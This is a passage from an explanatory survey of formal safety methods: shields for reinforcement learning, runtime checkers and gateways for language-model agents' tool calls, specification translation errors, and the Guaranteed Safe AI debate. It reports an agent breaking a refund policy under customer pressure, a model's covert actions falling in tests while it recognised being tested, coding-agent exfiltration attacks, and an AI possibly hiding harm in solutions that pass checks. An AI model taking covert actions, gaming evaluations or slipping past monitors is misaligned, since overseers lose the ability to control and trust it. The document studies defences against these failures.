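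New obstacles may also come into view at any moment, so Corsi and colleagues surround the visible square with an imaginary fence. Every permitted action then leaves the robot a way to stay safe inside the area it can see. If the robot has no safe plan within its next view, it keeps using the previous shield. Corsi and colleagues prove that, provided the obstacles don't move, the robot never hits one and never runs out of permitted actions.

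Preparing the shields took between 3 and 19 minutes, depending on the grid. Updating them took between a fraction of a second and a few seconds per step on average, up to five times faster than computing a new shield each time. In the model, the robot chooses a new action every tenth of a second, so a real robot would have to stop and wait for the slower updates. The robot also sometimes got stuck, which the safety rule permits.

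### Models that change or turn out to be wrong

Designers often lack a good model when they start. *Dynamic Shielding for Reinforcement Learning in Black-Box Environments* (2022) builds one from observations while the policy trains. Such methods usually give strong guarantees only once the model is accurate, but the model is least accurate early in training, when the policy acts almost at random and a shield matters most. *Adaptive Shielding via Parametric Safety Proofs* (2025) is more limited: engineers fix the form of the safety proof, and the shield adjusts only certain numbers within known bounds. For the cart, one such number could be brake strength.

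*Adaptive GR(1)-Specification Repair for Liveness-Preserving Shielding in Reinforcement Learning* (Georgescu, Goodall and colleagues, 2025) describes a shield that can change its logical assumptions. GR(1) is a part of LTL for specifications of the form "if the environment meets these assumptions, the system keeps these guarantees". Programs can solve the resulting games in polynomial time, whereas games for full LTL can take doubly exponential time.

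One of their examples is a pump in a mine. The pump must run after high water, to prevent flooding, and must be off after methane appears, to prevent an explosion. The designers assume that high water and methane never occur together. If they do, the two rules conflict and the original shield has no correct action to choose. The system then pauses the policy and repairs the specification in two stages:

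1. A program that learns logical rules from examples weakens the assumption until it fits what has just happened.
2. A second program checks whether the system can still keep its guarantees. If it can't, the first program weakens those too. Here the pump has to run after high water only if there is no methane.

Georgescu and colleagues trained policies while the assumption held and then tested them in a mine where it could fail. In the table, "Obeys the rules" refers to the test, and a reward closer to zero is better.

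| Controller | Obeys the rules | Reward in the test |
|---|---|---|
| Learned policy, no shield | never | −672 |
| Learned policy, original shield | never | −747 |
| Learned policy, shield that repairs itself | always | −765 |
| Fixed program made from the repaired rules | always | −1,018 |

The repairing shield reduced the policy's reward somewhat, but the reward stayed well above that of the fixed program. In a version of Seaquest where oxygen began to run out twice as fast as the model predicted, the repaired shield still kept the submarine from running out of oxygen. It dropped only the goals, such as reaching a diver at a certain depth, that could no longer be met without breaking the oxygen rule.

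"Always" means that the policy obeyed the repaired rules, which are weaker than the designers' original ones. Georgescu and colleagues prove that the system can satisfy the new specification from its current state, but the procedure weakens the specification where necessary to achieve this. A repair also begins only after an assumption has failed. If the cart's brakes first turn out to be weak at d = 3 and v = 3, no new model will save it. The method does let people see which assumption failed and which guarantee the program weakened, and decide whether to accept the change.

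### Making something happen eventually

The mine also has a liveness rule that the system must always clear high water eventually. The second program showed that this was impossible under the original assumptions, because methane might never go away. Georgescu and colleagues had to add the assumption that the methane will always have later gaps of at least two steps. Even then, their shield only blocks actions that would make it permanently impossible to clear the water, so a policy could still keep putting the job off.

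Anand, Nayak and colleagues (2025), in *Follow the STARs*, present a shield that makes the policy act. It works on policies that choose their actions at random according to probabilities, as many trained policies do. Suppose a robot must keep returning to its charger, and at a certain junction its policy turns towards the charger with probability 0.1. Each time the robot passes the junction without turning, the shield adds a fixed amount γ to the weight of the turn, and then rescales the weights so that they again add up to 1. After n missed turns, the probability is

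(0.1 + γn) / (1 + γn)

With γ = 0.1, the probability of turning reaches 50% after eight missed turns. The shield also removes any action whose probability falls to a set threshold. If there is one other action and the threshold is 5%, the robot has to turn after at most 170 missed turns, and the count then restarts at zero. The same shield gives unsafe actions a probability of zero. The designers need to know which outcomes are possible, but not how likely they are.

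Anand and colleagues prove that designers can make the loss of reward as small as they like by choosing a small enough γ and threshold, provided the robot can meet the requirement from every state. The result holds for discounted reward, which counts early gains more than late ones. But a small γ delays the charging. With γ = 0.001, the probability reaches 50% only after 800 missed turns, by which time the battery may be flat. Designers can raise γ during the run when the battery is low, or set a deadline, which turns the requirement into a safety property that a safety game can handle.

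## Formal rules for the actions of language-model agents

The one-bit program is a shield for a single rule, but a shop's policy also covers whose order it is, how much the agent may pay, where the money goes and when a manager has to approve. Researchers and companies have built checkers that test a language-model agent's proposed actions against such rules, written in a formal language.

### Why tool calls suit logic

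A language model only produces text. A shop's agent, for example, pays a refund only when the software around the model recognises a tool call in that text and runs it. This software can hold the call while another program checks it. In *Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts*, Xiao, Liu and Nuzzo (2026) place their check at this point because the model's reasoning affects other systems only through its tool calls.

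A call also has a definite form. For example,

refund(order = 417, amount = 40, to = "paypal_9")

has a name and three fields, each with a value of a known type. A program can test whether the amount exceeds the price of the order, whereas nobody has a formula for whether a paragraph of prose is harmful.

The agent's messages to customers are harder to check. A reply can reveal a stranger's address, or it can promise a refund that the shop will never pay, even if the agent doesn't call the refund tool. Xiao and colleagues can check messages against text patterns, which would catch a credit card number but not every way of making a promise.

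### One refund call

Suppose Ana has returned a $40 kettle she bought by card. She passes the identity check and asks for the refund to go to her PayPal account. τ-bench's retail policy requires refunds to go to the original payment method or an existing gift card.

1. The agent proposes the call above.
2. The checker holds the call and looks up the recorded facts. Its log contains a successful identity check for Ana. The order database shows that order 417 is hers and that she paid $40 by card.
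3. A solver tests the rules with these facts filled in. The customer, the order and the amount pass, but "paypal_9" is neither Ana's card nor a gift card.
4. The checker blocks the call and returns the reason to the model.
5. The agent tells Ana that it can only refund her card. She agrees, and it proposes the call again with the card as the destination. The rules now hold, so the payment tool runs.

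Some checkers can also replace a forbidden call with another action, such as handing the case to a member of staff.

The checker takes the facts in step 2 from the log and the database. If it relied on the model's summary of the conversation instead, a persuasive customer might be able to change them.

Kamath and colleagues describe a test customer who makes the same demand as Ana and threatens to complain. Claude Sonnet 4.5 tried to send the refund to PayPal, although its instructions contained the rule. With their checker in place, the model refused and passed the customer to a human agent.

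### Checking a call while the model writes it

That checker, Agent-C, can act before a call is complete. A language model writes one token at a time, assigning a probability to every possible next token. Agent-C parses the unfinished call, queries the shop's records, and uses an SMT solver to test whether the log would still satisfy the rules with this call added. An SMT solver decides whether any values satisfy a set of conditions, which can involve numbers and text. If the call breaks a rule, Agent-C goes back and has the model choose again, with a penalty on the choice that failed. In Ana's case, it could keep the order number and have the model rewrite only the destination.

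Agent-C can rewrite a single field only if it has the probabilities of all possible tokens, which the companies behind closed models do not provide. With closed models such as GPT-5, it has to reject larger pieces of output and request new ones, much like an ordinary gate that allows retries.

Kamath and colleagues tested Agent-C on τ-bench's retail and airline tasks. "Conformance" below measures how well the agent followed the policy, and "utility" is the share of tasks it completed while complying.

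| Model | Checker | Conformance | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | none | 83.7% | 66.1% |
| GPT-5 | Agent-C | 100% | 70.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | none | 77.4% | 71.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Agent-C | 100% | 75.2% |

The 100% follows from the design, because a call that breaks the formal rules never runs. A checker that blocked every call would also reach 100%, so the increase in utility is more informative. It shows that the agents could usually find a permitted way to finish after a rejection. But an agent that pays a refund to the wrong account gets no credit for that task, so the table doesn't show whether the unchecked agents finished more tasks overall, including those they finished by breaking rules. Both models date from 2025, and newer ones may break fewer rules without a checker.

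### Checking a finished call

Other systems wait until the model has written the whole call. Wang, Poskitt and Sun (2025), in *AgentSpec*, define a language in which each rule has an event, a condition and a response. The shop's refund rule might look like this:

```
rule @unverified_refund
trigger Refund
check !is_verified
enforce stop
end
```

Before the agent uses the refund tool, AgentSpec runs the test "is_verified", which an engineer has to write, and stops the agent if the test fails. The rule could instead trigger a different action, require the user's confirmation, or have a language model re-examine the plan.

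Stopping is a stronger response than re-examination because it works whatever the model outputs, while re-examination leaves the decision to a language model. Asking the user to confirm makes sense when an assistant spends its owner's money, as in Wang and colleagues' example. In the shop, however, the user may be the fraudster, so an employee would have to confirm instead.

In tests, AgentSpec prevented over 90% of unsafe runs by agents that write code. It stopped all hazardous actions in ten categories of household-robot task and all traffic violations in a set of driving scenarios. Checking the rules took milliseconds. AgentSpec can block only the dangers its rules describe. When OpenAI's o1 model wrote the household rules, they caught about 71% of the hazards.

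Xiao and colleagues' system, ContrAgent, is designed for rules about the order of events. An engineer writes a contract with an assumption about the environment and a guarantee about the agent. In one example, the contract assumes that a policy service supplies valid authorisations and guarantees that the agent pays refunds only within the authorised limit. ContrAgent turns each contract into a finite automaton, as in the construction of runtime monitors. Before each tool call, it checks a fixed set of facts, such as which tool the agent is calling and how many refunds it has paid, and moves the automaton one step. This is much faster than asking a language model to judge the call, and the same call in the same circumstances always gets the same verdict.

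ContrAgent uses a version of LTL for traces that end, so it can reach a verdict on the rule that every request eventually gets an answer. A monitor for infinite traces can never reach one. ContrAgent's contract stays open while a request is unanswered and fails if the conversation ends without an answer. The shop could run the same automaton over last month's recordings to find customers who never got an answer, but the automaton cannot make the agent reply.

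Keeping assumptions separate also helps explain failures. If the authorisation service breaks down, ContrAgent records a failed assumption instead of a fault by the agent. It still blocks the call once the failure is definite, so the shop doesn't rely on a broken service when paying refunds.

### Commands with hidden effects

The fields of a refund call show what the call is meant to do, but the text of a shell command may not. Coding agents often operate a computer through shell commands, and a command such as "python report.py" may write a harmless report or upload the customer database. *Tether* (Sistla, Solko-Breslin and colleagues, 2026) therefore runs each command on a disposable layer over the file system, while a proxy holds its outgoing network requests. Tether records the command's system calls and translates them into a few abstract actions, such as "read", "copy" and "upload".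 If the policy permits all of these actions, Tether makes the file changes permanent and releases the requests. Otherwise it discards both.

In one example, an agent may upload a status report but not a sensitive file that lists the company's servers. The first upload of the report succeeds. The agent then copies the server list over the report. The policy permits this, but the report now carries the label "sensitive", so Tether blocks the same upload command when the agent repeats it. The label would also follow the data through any number of intermediate copies.

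Tether overestimates the flow of data by design. If a script reads one file and then writes another, Tether treats the second as containing data from the first. This avoids missed leaks but blocks some harmless commands.

The policy is written in Lean, a programming language in which people can also write proofs that a small program checks. Sistla and colleagues proved, for example, that a blocked action leaves the recorded labels unchanged. An engineer can also prove that a particular policy never allows network access after the agent has read a sensitive file, whatever sequence of abstract actions the agent attempts. The monitor runs the same Lean definition that the proofs are about, so there is no second version of the policy that might differ from it.

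These proofs take the abstract actions as given. The trusted base also includes the operating system, the software that records the command's operations, the network proxy, and the translation into abstract actions. Sistla and colleagues tested the translation on many generated inputs but did not prove it correct, so Tether could still miss an upload.

Tether was evaluated on 344 runs in which a coding agent attempted an attack and 1,590 harmless runs, from two benchmarks. It blocked every attack within its scope and wrongly blocked 2.3% of the harmless runs on one benchmark and 5.0% on the other. The scope excludes runs that involve things Tether doesn't trace in detail, such as databases and background programs, although Tether can detect and block interactions with them. It also excludes attacks that break no rule about data or privileges. For example, Tether's labels can't reveal that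 an agent has written a program that quietly miscalculates refunds.

### AWS Greenlight

On 1 December 2026, Amazon's cloud division, AWS, released a preview of Greenlight, a commercial service. *AWS greenlights autonomous AI agents to take control* (Wheatley, 2026) reports that most businesses have people review an agent's critical decisions, so the agent has to wait. AWS hopes that enforced rules will let companies delegate more to agents.

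*AWS Greenlight uses math to stop AI agents from breaking company rules* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes a system in which an agent starts with no access to any tool or network address. The company chooses which connections to allow, and a language model drafts rules from the company's procedures, security standards and logs of tool calls. A solver checks for conflicting rules and for routes to resources that the agent should not reach. Employees can see which recorded calls a proposed rule would have blocked before they accept it. A gateway or sandbox outside the agent's own software applies the approved rules to each call, so the agent can't change or bypass them.

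Industry analyst Frank Dickson, quoted in CBINEWS's *AWS推出Greenlight* (2026), points out that AWS and Microsoft already offered such gateways. He thinks the main advance is analyzing the rules before they take effect.

| System | When it checks | What decides | What happens to a forbidden action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent-C | While the model writes the call | SMT solver | The model writes another call |
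| AgentSpec | Before the call runs | Rules with conditions | It stops, or a person, a model or another action takes over |
| ContrAgent | Before the call runs, or later on a recording | Automaton | The gate blocks it, or the report marks a failure |
| Tether | After a trial run | Policy program in Lean | Tether discards its effects |
| Greenlight | Before the call runs | Approved rules | The gateway or sandbox blocks it |

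### Asking a solver about the rules

A solver can also compare two policies before any customer arrives. Kamath and colleagues formalise the rule about refund destinations as follows: the refund goes to the original payment method, or the text that identifies the destination contains "gift_card". The English rule says "an existing gift card", and a careful manager would add that the card must be in the customer's own account. We can ask a solver whether the first policy permits anything that the manager's stricter one forbids:

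```
(declare-const original Bool)  ; original payment method
(declare-const gift_card Bool) ; identifier contains "gift_card"
(declare-const own Bool)       ; in the customer's account

; the current policy permits the refund
(assert (or original gift_card))

; the stricter policy forbids it
(assert (not (or original (and gift_card own))))

(check-sat)
(get-model)
```

The solver returns "sat", which means that such a refund exists, and gives an example in which "original" is false, "gift_card" is true and "own" is false. The current policy therefore lets the agent send Ana's refund to a stranger's gift card, although the payment tool might reject that card. If the engineer adds the missing condition to the current policy and repeats the query, the solver returns "unsat", which means that no refund can satisfy one policy and violate the other.

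The method also works with numbers. If the current policy allows refunds up to $100 and the stricter one up to $80, the solver returns an amount that only the current policy allows, such as $90. AWS has for years used automated reasoning in a similar way to check whether a customer's storage settings leave any files open to the internet.

Some dangers appear only when the agent combines several calls. Suppose the agent may change a customer's email address without a check, and the identity check consists of sending a code to the address on file. A fraudster asks the agent to replace Ana's address with his own, receives the code, passes the check and collects her refund. The shop's refund rule holds throughout, because "verified" is true before the agent pays. According to Dickson, Greenlight's solver searches every order in which the agent could call its tools for permissions that are dangerous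 only in combination. It could find this route only if its rules and its model of the tools connect the email address with the identity check.

CBINEWS lists several other limits that Dickson found in AWS's documentation:

- The analysis assumes that tools report truthfully what they did, so an identity check that wrongly returns "verified" is outside the proof.
- A rule written for one spelling of a value does not cover another spelling.
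- The check on permissions covers the gateway that the customer names, and does not establish that the agent can't reach a different one.
- Some questions have no conclusive answer.

Wheatley's report that Greenlight makes repeat testing unnecessary is true, at most, of tests for whether an agent can break a rule. The shop still has to find out how many customers its agent can serve properly while the rules are in force.

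### Safe success rate

The usual measure for this is the safe success rate, the share of all tasks that the agent completes correctly without breaking any rule:

safe success rate = tasks completed correctly with no violation / all tasks

Suppose an agent handles 100 requests and completes 60 correctly, but breaks a rule in 15 of those 60. Its success rate is 60% and its safe success rate is 45%. An agent that refuses every request never breaks the refund rule, but its safe success rate is zero.

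*The Verifier Tax* (Sah, Sah and colleagues, 2026) measured this rate on τ-bench's 50 airline and 115 retail tasks. It tested two small open-weight models, GPT-OSS-20B and GLM-4-9B, in three arrangements. In the first, the model called tools directly. In the second, the same model also planned each step and checked its own proposed actions. The third added the policy to the model's instructions for checking. If a check rejected an action, the agent received a criticism and could try again. Each model attempted every task three times in each arrangement, for a total of 2,970 conversations.

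The checker intercepted up to 94% of the actions that broke the policy, though the paper's introduction gives this figure as a share of conversations. Yet in most settings the agents completed fewer than 5% of tasks both correctly and safely. Blocked agents often took other unsafe routes or failed to finish. After at least one rejection, GPT-OSS-20B completed the task in 21% of cases in the simpler setting and in close to zero in complex retail tasks. The extra planning and checking also multiplied token use by 2.0 to 2.8, an overhead that Sah and colleagues call the verifier tax.

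### Why the two results differ

Agent-C and the checker in Sah and colleagues' *The Verifier Tax* both block tool calls on τ-bench. Agents with Agent-C completed about 70% to 75% of tasks without breaking the rules, while agents with the other checker did so on under 5% of tasks in most settings. Several differences could explain this gap.

The models were very different. GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 were among the best available in 2025, and an agent needs some skill to find another way after a rejection. Sah and colleagues also ended conversations after 15 turns for GPT-OSS-20B and 30 for GLM-4-9B, which left few turns for trying alternatives.

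The checkers also differed. Sah and colleagues used the same small language model to propose actions and to check them against a policy. After three failed attempts, the system accepted the last proposal even if the checker still objected, so a persistent agent could get any call through. They counted the resulting violations, but such a checker doesn't enforce a rule the way the one-bit program does.

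The two teams may also have counted different things as violations. Sah and colleagues included missing identity checks, missing customer confirmations and made-up data, whereas Agent-C enforces the rules its engineers formalized. An agent could satisfy those rules and still fail Sah and colleagues' broader audit.

Another of Kamath and colleagues' experiments helps to separate these explanations, because it keeps the model and the tasks the same. They ran Qwen3-32B, a fairly small open-weight model, on the retail tasks with different checkers:

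| Checker | Utility |
|---|---|
| None | 25.5% |
| DynaGuard, a language model that reads the policy | 9.6% |
| AgentSpec | 37.4% |
| Agent-C | 53.3% |

The language-model checker cut utility by more than half, consistent with the term "verifier tax", while Agent-C doubled utility. This is evidence that the kind of checker matters, and that a small model can recover from rejections if the checker is accurate and helps it find a permitted call. However, the evidence comes from the team that built Agent-C, and the model is still larger than the two Sah and colleagues used.

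Dantas and colleagues give the verifier-tax finding their lowest certainty rating because it rests on a single study. They consider runtime monitoring the most mature way to enforce rules on language-model agents, but note that its guarantees cover only single steps or short sequences. A guarantee about single steps is enough for the refund rule, since it is always possible to withhold a payment, but not to ensure that the customer gets what she is entitled to.

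### Training a model on the written policy

Developers can train the model itself to apply a policy, instead of checking the agent's calls. OpenAI calls its version "deliberative alignment". It first gives a model the text of a safety policy and has it answer requests with written reasoning that refers to the policy. Another model selects the good examples. OpenAI then trains a model on these examples without showing it the policy, so it learns to recall the relevant parts. Finally, reinforcement learning rewards answers that a judge with access to the policy rates highly.

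A refund agent trained this way might reason that the policy allows refunds only to the original card or a gift card, and tell Ana it can't use PayPal. It would not need to have a call rejected first. It could also apply rules that nobody can formalise. Shashi Bellamkonda, another analyst quoted by CBINEWS, contrasts a cap on refunds, which a finance department can state exactly, with an instruction to use good judgement with upset customers. A gateway can enforce the cap, but only a person or a trained model can interpret the instruction.

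The evidence for such training comes from tests. In 2025 OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reported tests of a version of OpenAI's o3 model that had learned a policy against covert actions, such as withholding or distorting information. The rate of covert actions fell from 13% to 0.4%. But the model also became more likely to recognise that it was being tested, and the researchers could not rule out that this explained part of the fall. Evidence is also limited for Constitutional AI, an earlier Anthropic method that trains models with feedback based on written principles. Dantas and colleagues rated the original study as one of 12 in their review with a high risk of bias.

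Kamath and colleagues' runs without a checker are closer to the shop's situation. In these runs, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the policy in their instructions but did not always follow it. Neither model had special training on this policy, and such training might have improved the result.

Even a violation rate of 0.4% would mean 40 violations in 10,000 conversations. A gateway with a correct rule and accurate records would block a violation such as a call for an unverified refund, but it would probably let through a false promise to a customer.

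## Whether the symbols match the world

A gateway protects the shop only if its rule is correct and its records are accurate, and a solver cannot establish either. The guarantees in earlier sections have the form E, S ⊨ P, meaning that the system S satisfies the property P in any environment that behaves as E describes. The shop can rely on such a guarantee only if three further assumptions hold: P expresses what the manager meant; the symbols in P, such as "verified", match the facts they stand for; and E allows for everything the world can do. These assumptions are needed whether an agent reasons with P, a shield enforces it or a designer proves it.

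### Rules that mean something else

Someone has to translate the shop's policy from English into logic, and language models now do much of this work. A wrong translation often produces no error message.

*Planetarium* (Zuo, Piedrahita Velez and colleagues, 2024) measures how often language models produce a valid formal description of the wrong task. The researchers had models translate descriptions of simple tasks, such as moving balls between rooms, into PDDL, a formal language that planning programs read. A planner can find a good plan for the wrong task, so they wrote a program that compares each translation with a reference. It turns both into graphs of objects and relations, adds any facts that must hold whenever the goal is reached, and tests whether the graphs match. Of GPT-4o's translations, 96.1% were well formed and 94.4% had a solution, but only 24.8% described the right task.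 Many of the errors occurred because the models added object types, which are common in published PDDL but absent from two of the three domains in the test.

Those figures are now out of date. In 2026, Rosa, Santos and colleagues tested newer models on about 60 Planetarium problems for their paper *Grounded Evaluation and Repair for NL-to-PDDL Problem Generation*. GPT-5.5 got 93.2% right on the first attempt and Claude Opus 4.7 got 96.7%. Dantas and colleagues also call specification the bottleneck for safe agents, but the success rates they cite as support, 24.8% to 34.2%, come from Planetarium's 2024 models.

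The remaining errors are hard to notice. Rosa and colleagues let each model revise its work using feedback from a parser, a planner, a plan validator and a language model acting as critic. All 59 of GPT-5.5's completed problems eventually passed every check, yet four still described the wrong task. Human auditors agreed with the verdicts of a weaker critic, GPT-4.1-mini, in only 13 of 24 cases. On harder problems involving time and quantities, only 7% to 25% of the newer models' translations matched the reference, though the comparison is strict and some translations that didn't match may have been valid.

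Results for temporal logic are weaker. In *Automatic Translation of Unstructured Requirements into Linear Temporal Logic*, Newcomb and Ochoa (2026) took 15 requirements from real software documents and had six models translate each one five times. GPT 5.2 was right 83% of the time, Gemini 3 Pro 81% and Claude Opus 4.5 75%. Newer models have overtaken all three.

One of the hardest requirements to translate was also one of the simplest to read. It allowed a manual override except under two conditions, and only 17% of the translations were correct. Models often wrote that if neither condition holds, the override is permitted, which doesn't forbid the override when either condition holds. The same mistake would turn "only verified customers may have a refund" into "if a customer is verified, she may have a refund", which an agent could satisfy while refunding everyone.

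Models also sometimes defined "connection successful" and "connection unsuccessful" as two separate propositions. Unless another rule makes them mutually exclusive, a checker will accept a trace in which both are true.

Other translations leave conditions out. According to *Structured Decomposition for Reliable LLM-Generated Access Control Policies* (2026), generated access rules omitted an ownership condition in 60% of cases and a status condition in 44%. In the shop, this could mean a rule that checks who the customer is but not whose order she wants refunded. Simple checks outside the language model compared each rule with the original text and reported missing conditions, which reduced both rates to zero on the test data. Such checks find only the kinds of omission that engineers anticipated.

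Accuracy also varies greatly between tests. *NeuroNL2LTL* (2026) presents a specialised translator whose formulas were well formed in 93.7% of cases but had the right meaning in only 27.8%. It still did better than the 2024 general models it was compared with.

Small error rates add up over a whole policy. *Inverting the Shield* (2026) reports that 92.06% of its translations of AI companies' policies were strictly accurate, as judged by a language model. If a policy has 20 rules and each translation independently has that chance of being accurate, the chance that all 20 are accurate is about 19%.

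*Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026) recommends checking that every requirement in the policy text has at least one formal rule and that every formal rule has a basis in the text. *interwhen* (2026) uses Lean to check the programs that a language model writes to enforce a policy, including one that compares a refund's destination with the original payment source. People still have to confirm that the formal specification agrees with the policy.

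Even a perfect translation of a policy into logic preserves the policy's mistakes. Suppose refunds may go only to the original card or an existing gift card. A customer who has cancelled her card and has no gift card cannot get a refund, which the manager probably did not intend.

### An identity check that is sometimes wrong

Suppose the refund rule is exactly what the manager wants, but the identity tool wrongly accepts 0.5% of impostors. If fraudsters make 10,000 requests, about 50 will lead to refunds. The one-bit program still works correctly, and the runtime monitor records no violation.

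| Who asks | Identity tool reports | Agent pays | Monitor's verdict | Refund to an impostor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | success | yes | true | no |
| Impostor, rejected | failure | no | undecided | no |
| Impostor, accepted | success | yes | true | yes |

The monitor receives the same events in the first and last rows, so no formula about those events can distinguish the two rows. As with the BDI agent's beliefs, the proof covers only what the identity tool reported and doesn't establish who is asking.

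The shop can reduce the error by limiting attempts, but not by proving more about the refund program. If each fraudster may try ten times, and each attempt has an independent 0.5% chance of success, then 1 − 0.995¹⁰, or about 4.9%, will get through. That is roughly 490 refunds, compared with 50 if each fraudster may try only once.

A second check can help even more. Dalrymple and colleagues point out that if two components each fail at most once in n cases, and their failures are independent, both fail at most once in n² cases. Two such identity checks would let through one impostor in 40,000, or an average of 0.25 refunds per 10,000 requests. But the failures aren't independent if both checks send a code to the same phone, because a thief who has the phone passes both.

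Measuring the error rate requires information that the monitor doesn't have. The shop could count complaints from customers whose refunds went to someone else, or pay testers to impersonate customers. If the testers made about 600 attempts and none was wrongly accepted, the shop could be 95% confident that the rate is below 0.5% for impostors like the testers, though real fraudsters may be more skilled.

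The problem is worse when a network supplies the symbol, because training can produce reasoning shortcuts, in which the network gives the right answers using symbols that mean the wrong things. The shop can at least test an identity tool against its stated purpose.

### Models that allow too much or too little

Let R be the set of traces the real world can produce and M the set the environment model allows. If M includes all of R, and every trace in M is safe, then every real trace is safe. A model checker can establish that every trace in M is safe, but whether M includes all of R depends on how the real world behaves.

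A model that includes everything in R, and perhaps more, is a conservative over-approximation. It does not need to be precise. The refund agent's model, for example, allows any customer message. Most of those messages will never arrive, but including them does no harm. The assumption that money leaves only through the refund tool is riskier, because it excludes possibilities such as the forgotten web form. Engineers who review a model should therefore look mainly at what it rules out.

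Over-approximation often has drawbacks, such as making the cart brake early in case of a gust. If a model allows almost anything, designers may be unable to prove any useful property, or the only safe system may be one that does nothing.

If designers cannot rule an event out, they can try to put an upper limit on its probability. Engineers who test the cart's brakes 1,000 times without a failure can be 95% confident that the brakes fail less than 0.3% of the time. At speed 3 and 3 metres from the wall, the cart needs three successful braking attempts in a row, so the chance of a crash is below about 0.9%, as long as the floor is no more slippery than in the tests.

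Such bounds are also easy to overstate. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest that if an autonomous car drives a million miles without a safety driver intervening, its failure rate is probably below one in a million miles. But a car that averaged one failure per million miles would still have a 37% chance of driving that far without one. Ruling out such a car with 95% confidence would take about three million miles without a failure. Dalrymple and colleagues add that other drivers may become more aggressive around autonomous cars as they get used to them, which would make the old figures unreliable.

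Engineers can also check the model against the system's behavior as it runs, as ModelPlex does. How quickly this reveals an error depends on the kind of assumption that is wrong. If the brakes never fail in the model, a single failure proves it wrong. If they fail 1% of the time in the model but 5% of the time in reality, the evidence builds up slowly. In 20 braking attempts, the chance of at least one failure is 18% at the lower rate and 64% at the higher one, so one failure doesn't settle which rate is right. The cart may crash before there is enough data to tell. A shield that repairs its assumptions has the same difficulty.

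### The Guaranteed Safe AI proposal

Dalrymple and colleagues proposed in 2024 that developers of powerful AI should have to provide quantitative guarantees of safety. Their approach, Guaranteed Safe AI, has three parts:

- The world model describes mathematically how the AI's actions affect its surroundings, and includes what the designers are unsure about.
- The safety specification states which effects are acceptable.
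- The verifier produces a proof, which other people can check, that the AI satisfies the specification in the world model.

The world model should cover every future effect that matters to the specification and over-approximate them where feasible. Dalrymple and colleagues compare AI to bridge building. About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, but better theory later reduced the failure rate to under 0.4% per decade.

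Two of the co-authors, Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro, had argued in *Provably Safe Systems* (2023) that building AI to provably satisfy its requirements is the only path that guarantees safe, controlled artificial general intelligence (AI that can do most things people can). That claim is stronger than the 2024 proposal, which also accepts weaker guarantees, such as an upper bound on the probability of harm.

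Two of the best-known critics of Guaranteed Safe AI are Andrew Dickson and Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who maintains Hypothesis, a widely used tool for testing Python programs. In his talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Hatfield-Dodds says he likes formal verification and wants it in a portfolio of methods, but thinks many papers claim too much for it. *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* quotes Dickson's objections and answers both critics.

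### The dispute, premise by premise

Hatfield-Dodds objects that even a small language model, with a few billion parameters, is far too large for verification tools. He adds that proofs that assume exact arithmetic are irrelevant to the real network, which computes with rounded numbers. The results of the 2026 verification competition support his point about size. But Guaranteed Safe AI doesn't require a proof about the weights, because the verifier can check each output before it takes effect, just as a shield can keep a cart safe under any policy.

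Dickson argues that any guarantee will apply to a severely simplified picture of the world, and that even this picture would need detailed data about the starting conditions. His example is the lander that took the Perseverance rover to Mars. Engineers had verified that its software was free of certain bugs, but this did not guarantee a safe landing. Hatfield-Dodds says that dividing the problem into a world model, a specification and a verifier has "just moved it around a bit", because someone still has to show that the model matches reality. He would rather people spent the time working out directly what could go wrong.

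The reply proposes over-approximation. A model can predict that a temperature will stay below 50 degrees without predicting its exact value, and this does not require complete data about the starting conditions. Models can also leave out most detail. Google DeepMind trained a table-tennis robot in a simulation that represented the soft rubber of the bat with three extra springs, and the robot could beat most human players. Nobody had proved how much the simulation might differ from reality, but a runtime monitor could detect a mismatch and switch to a backup controller.

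This is a good answer to the demand for complete data but only a partial answer to Hatfield-Dodds, because someone still has to establish that the temperature will stay below 50. The reply points out that every approach to AI safety depends on assumptions about the world, and that this one makes them explicit so that people can examine and improve them. That is an advantage, although an explicit assumption can still be false.

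**The strength of the guarantee.** Dickson would find advocates' claims more reasonable if they offered rough estimates of failure rates. He thinks they instead promise to prove failure rates of zero, when the best they could get is guarantees over short periods. The reply calls this a false dichotomy. Between these two options are proofs that a probability stays below some number, for example that a component has at most a 1% chance of overheating. A weaker kind of proof shows only that an estimate would converge on a correct bound if the computer ran for long enough.

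Verifying the system for short periods may also be enough. The system can shut down or enter a safe mode unless the verifier approves it for another period. In a Simplex design, the verifier only needs to show that the backup controller could still recover after the next step or two. This approach works where a safe mode exists, which is easier to arrange for a refund agent than for an aircraft.

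A very capable AI might also hide something harmful in a solution that passes the checks. The reply suggests requiring a proof that the solution is the only correct one. The AI could then choose only between giving that solution and declining to answer, so it would have no room to hide anything. Many practical tasks have more than one correct solution, and for these the reply says a limit on the AI's choice would be acceptable.

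Critics doubt that anyone can write down what "safe" means in an open environment. The reply proposes specifying which states a system must stay out of in one setting, without formalising human preferences in general. AI tools could search for surprising consequences of a draft specification. This fits the evidence on translation, where people needed help spotting formulas that looked right but had the wrong meaning.

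Dickson doesn't expect proofs that DNA synthesis machines are safe, that drones will never harm anyone or that chatbots will never misinform, so he expects even less from proofs against harder problems, such as losing control of an AI. The reply agrees about chatbots, because natural language is too open a domain. The approach suits areas with solid science and no chaotic dynamics, such as electricity grids and supply chains. It is meant to contain a powerful AI while people use its output, without changing the AI's goals.

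Hatfield-Dodds says that verifying that DNA is safe for humans would require something like a thousand years of progress in microbiology, and according to the reply, Dickson believes that predicting how dangerous a virus is would require simulating a whole body. The reply proposes a narrower test instead. For each protein of a virus and each protein on the surface of human cells, a program would calculate whether the pair could let the virus into the cell. If no pair could, the virus cannot infect people. Because the test is conservative, it would also reject some useful gene therapies.

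The narrower test avoids simulating a body, but the author accepts that it is beyond current capabilities in various ways. It also covers only viral infection. DNA that codes for a poison could do harm without a virus, so "safe DNA" would need further conditions. Tegmark and Omohundro's own example, a synthesiser that provably cannot make certain pathogens, was narrower still. Much of the disagreement is therefore about which property to prove.

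Dickson accepts that AI will make proofs easier, but says modelling and specification are the hardest work. If that work needs superhuman AI, the help will come too late. The reply's author expects ordinary AI assistants to draft models and find counterexamples while people keep control of the result.

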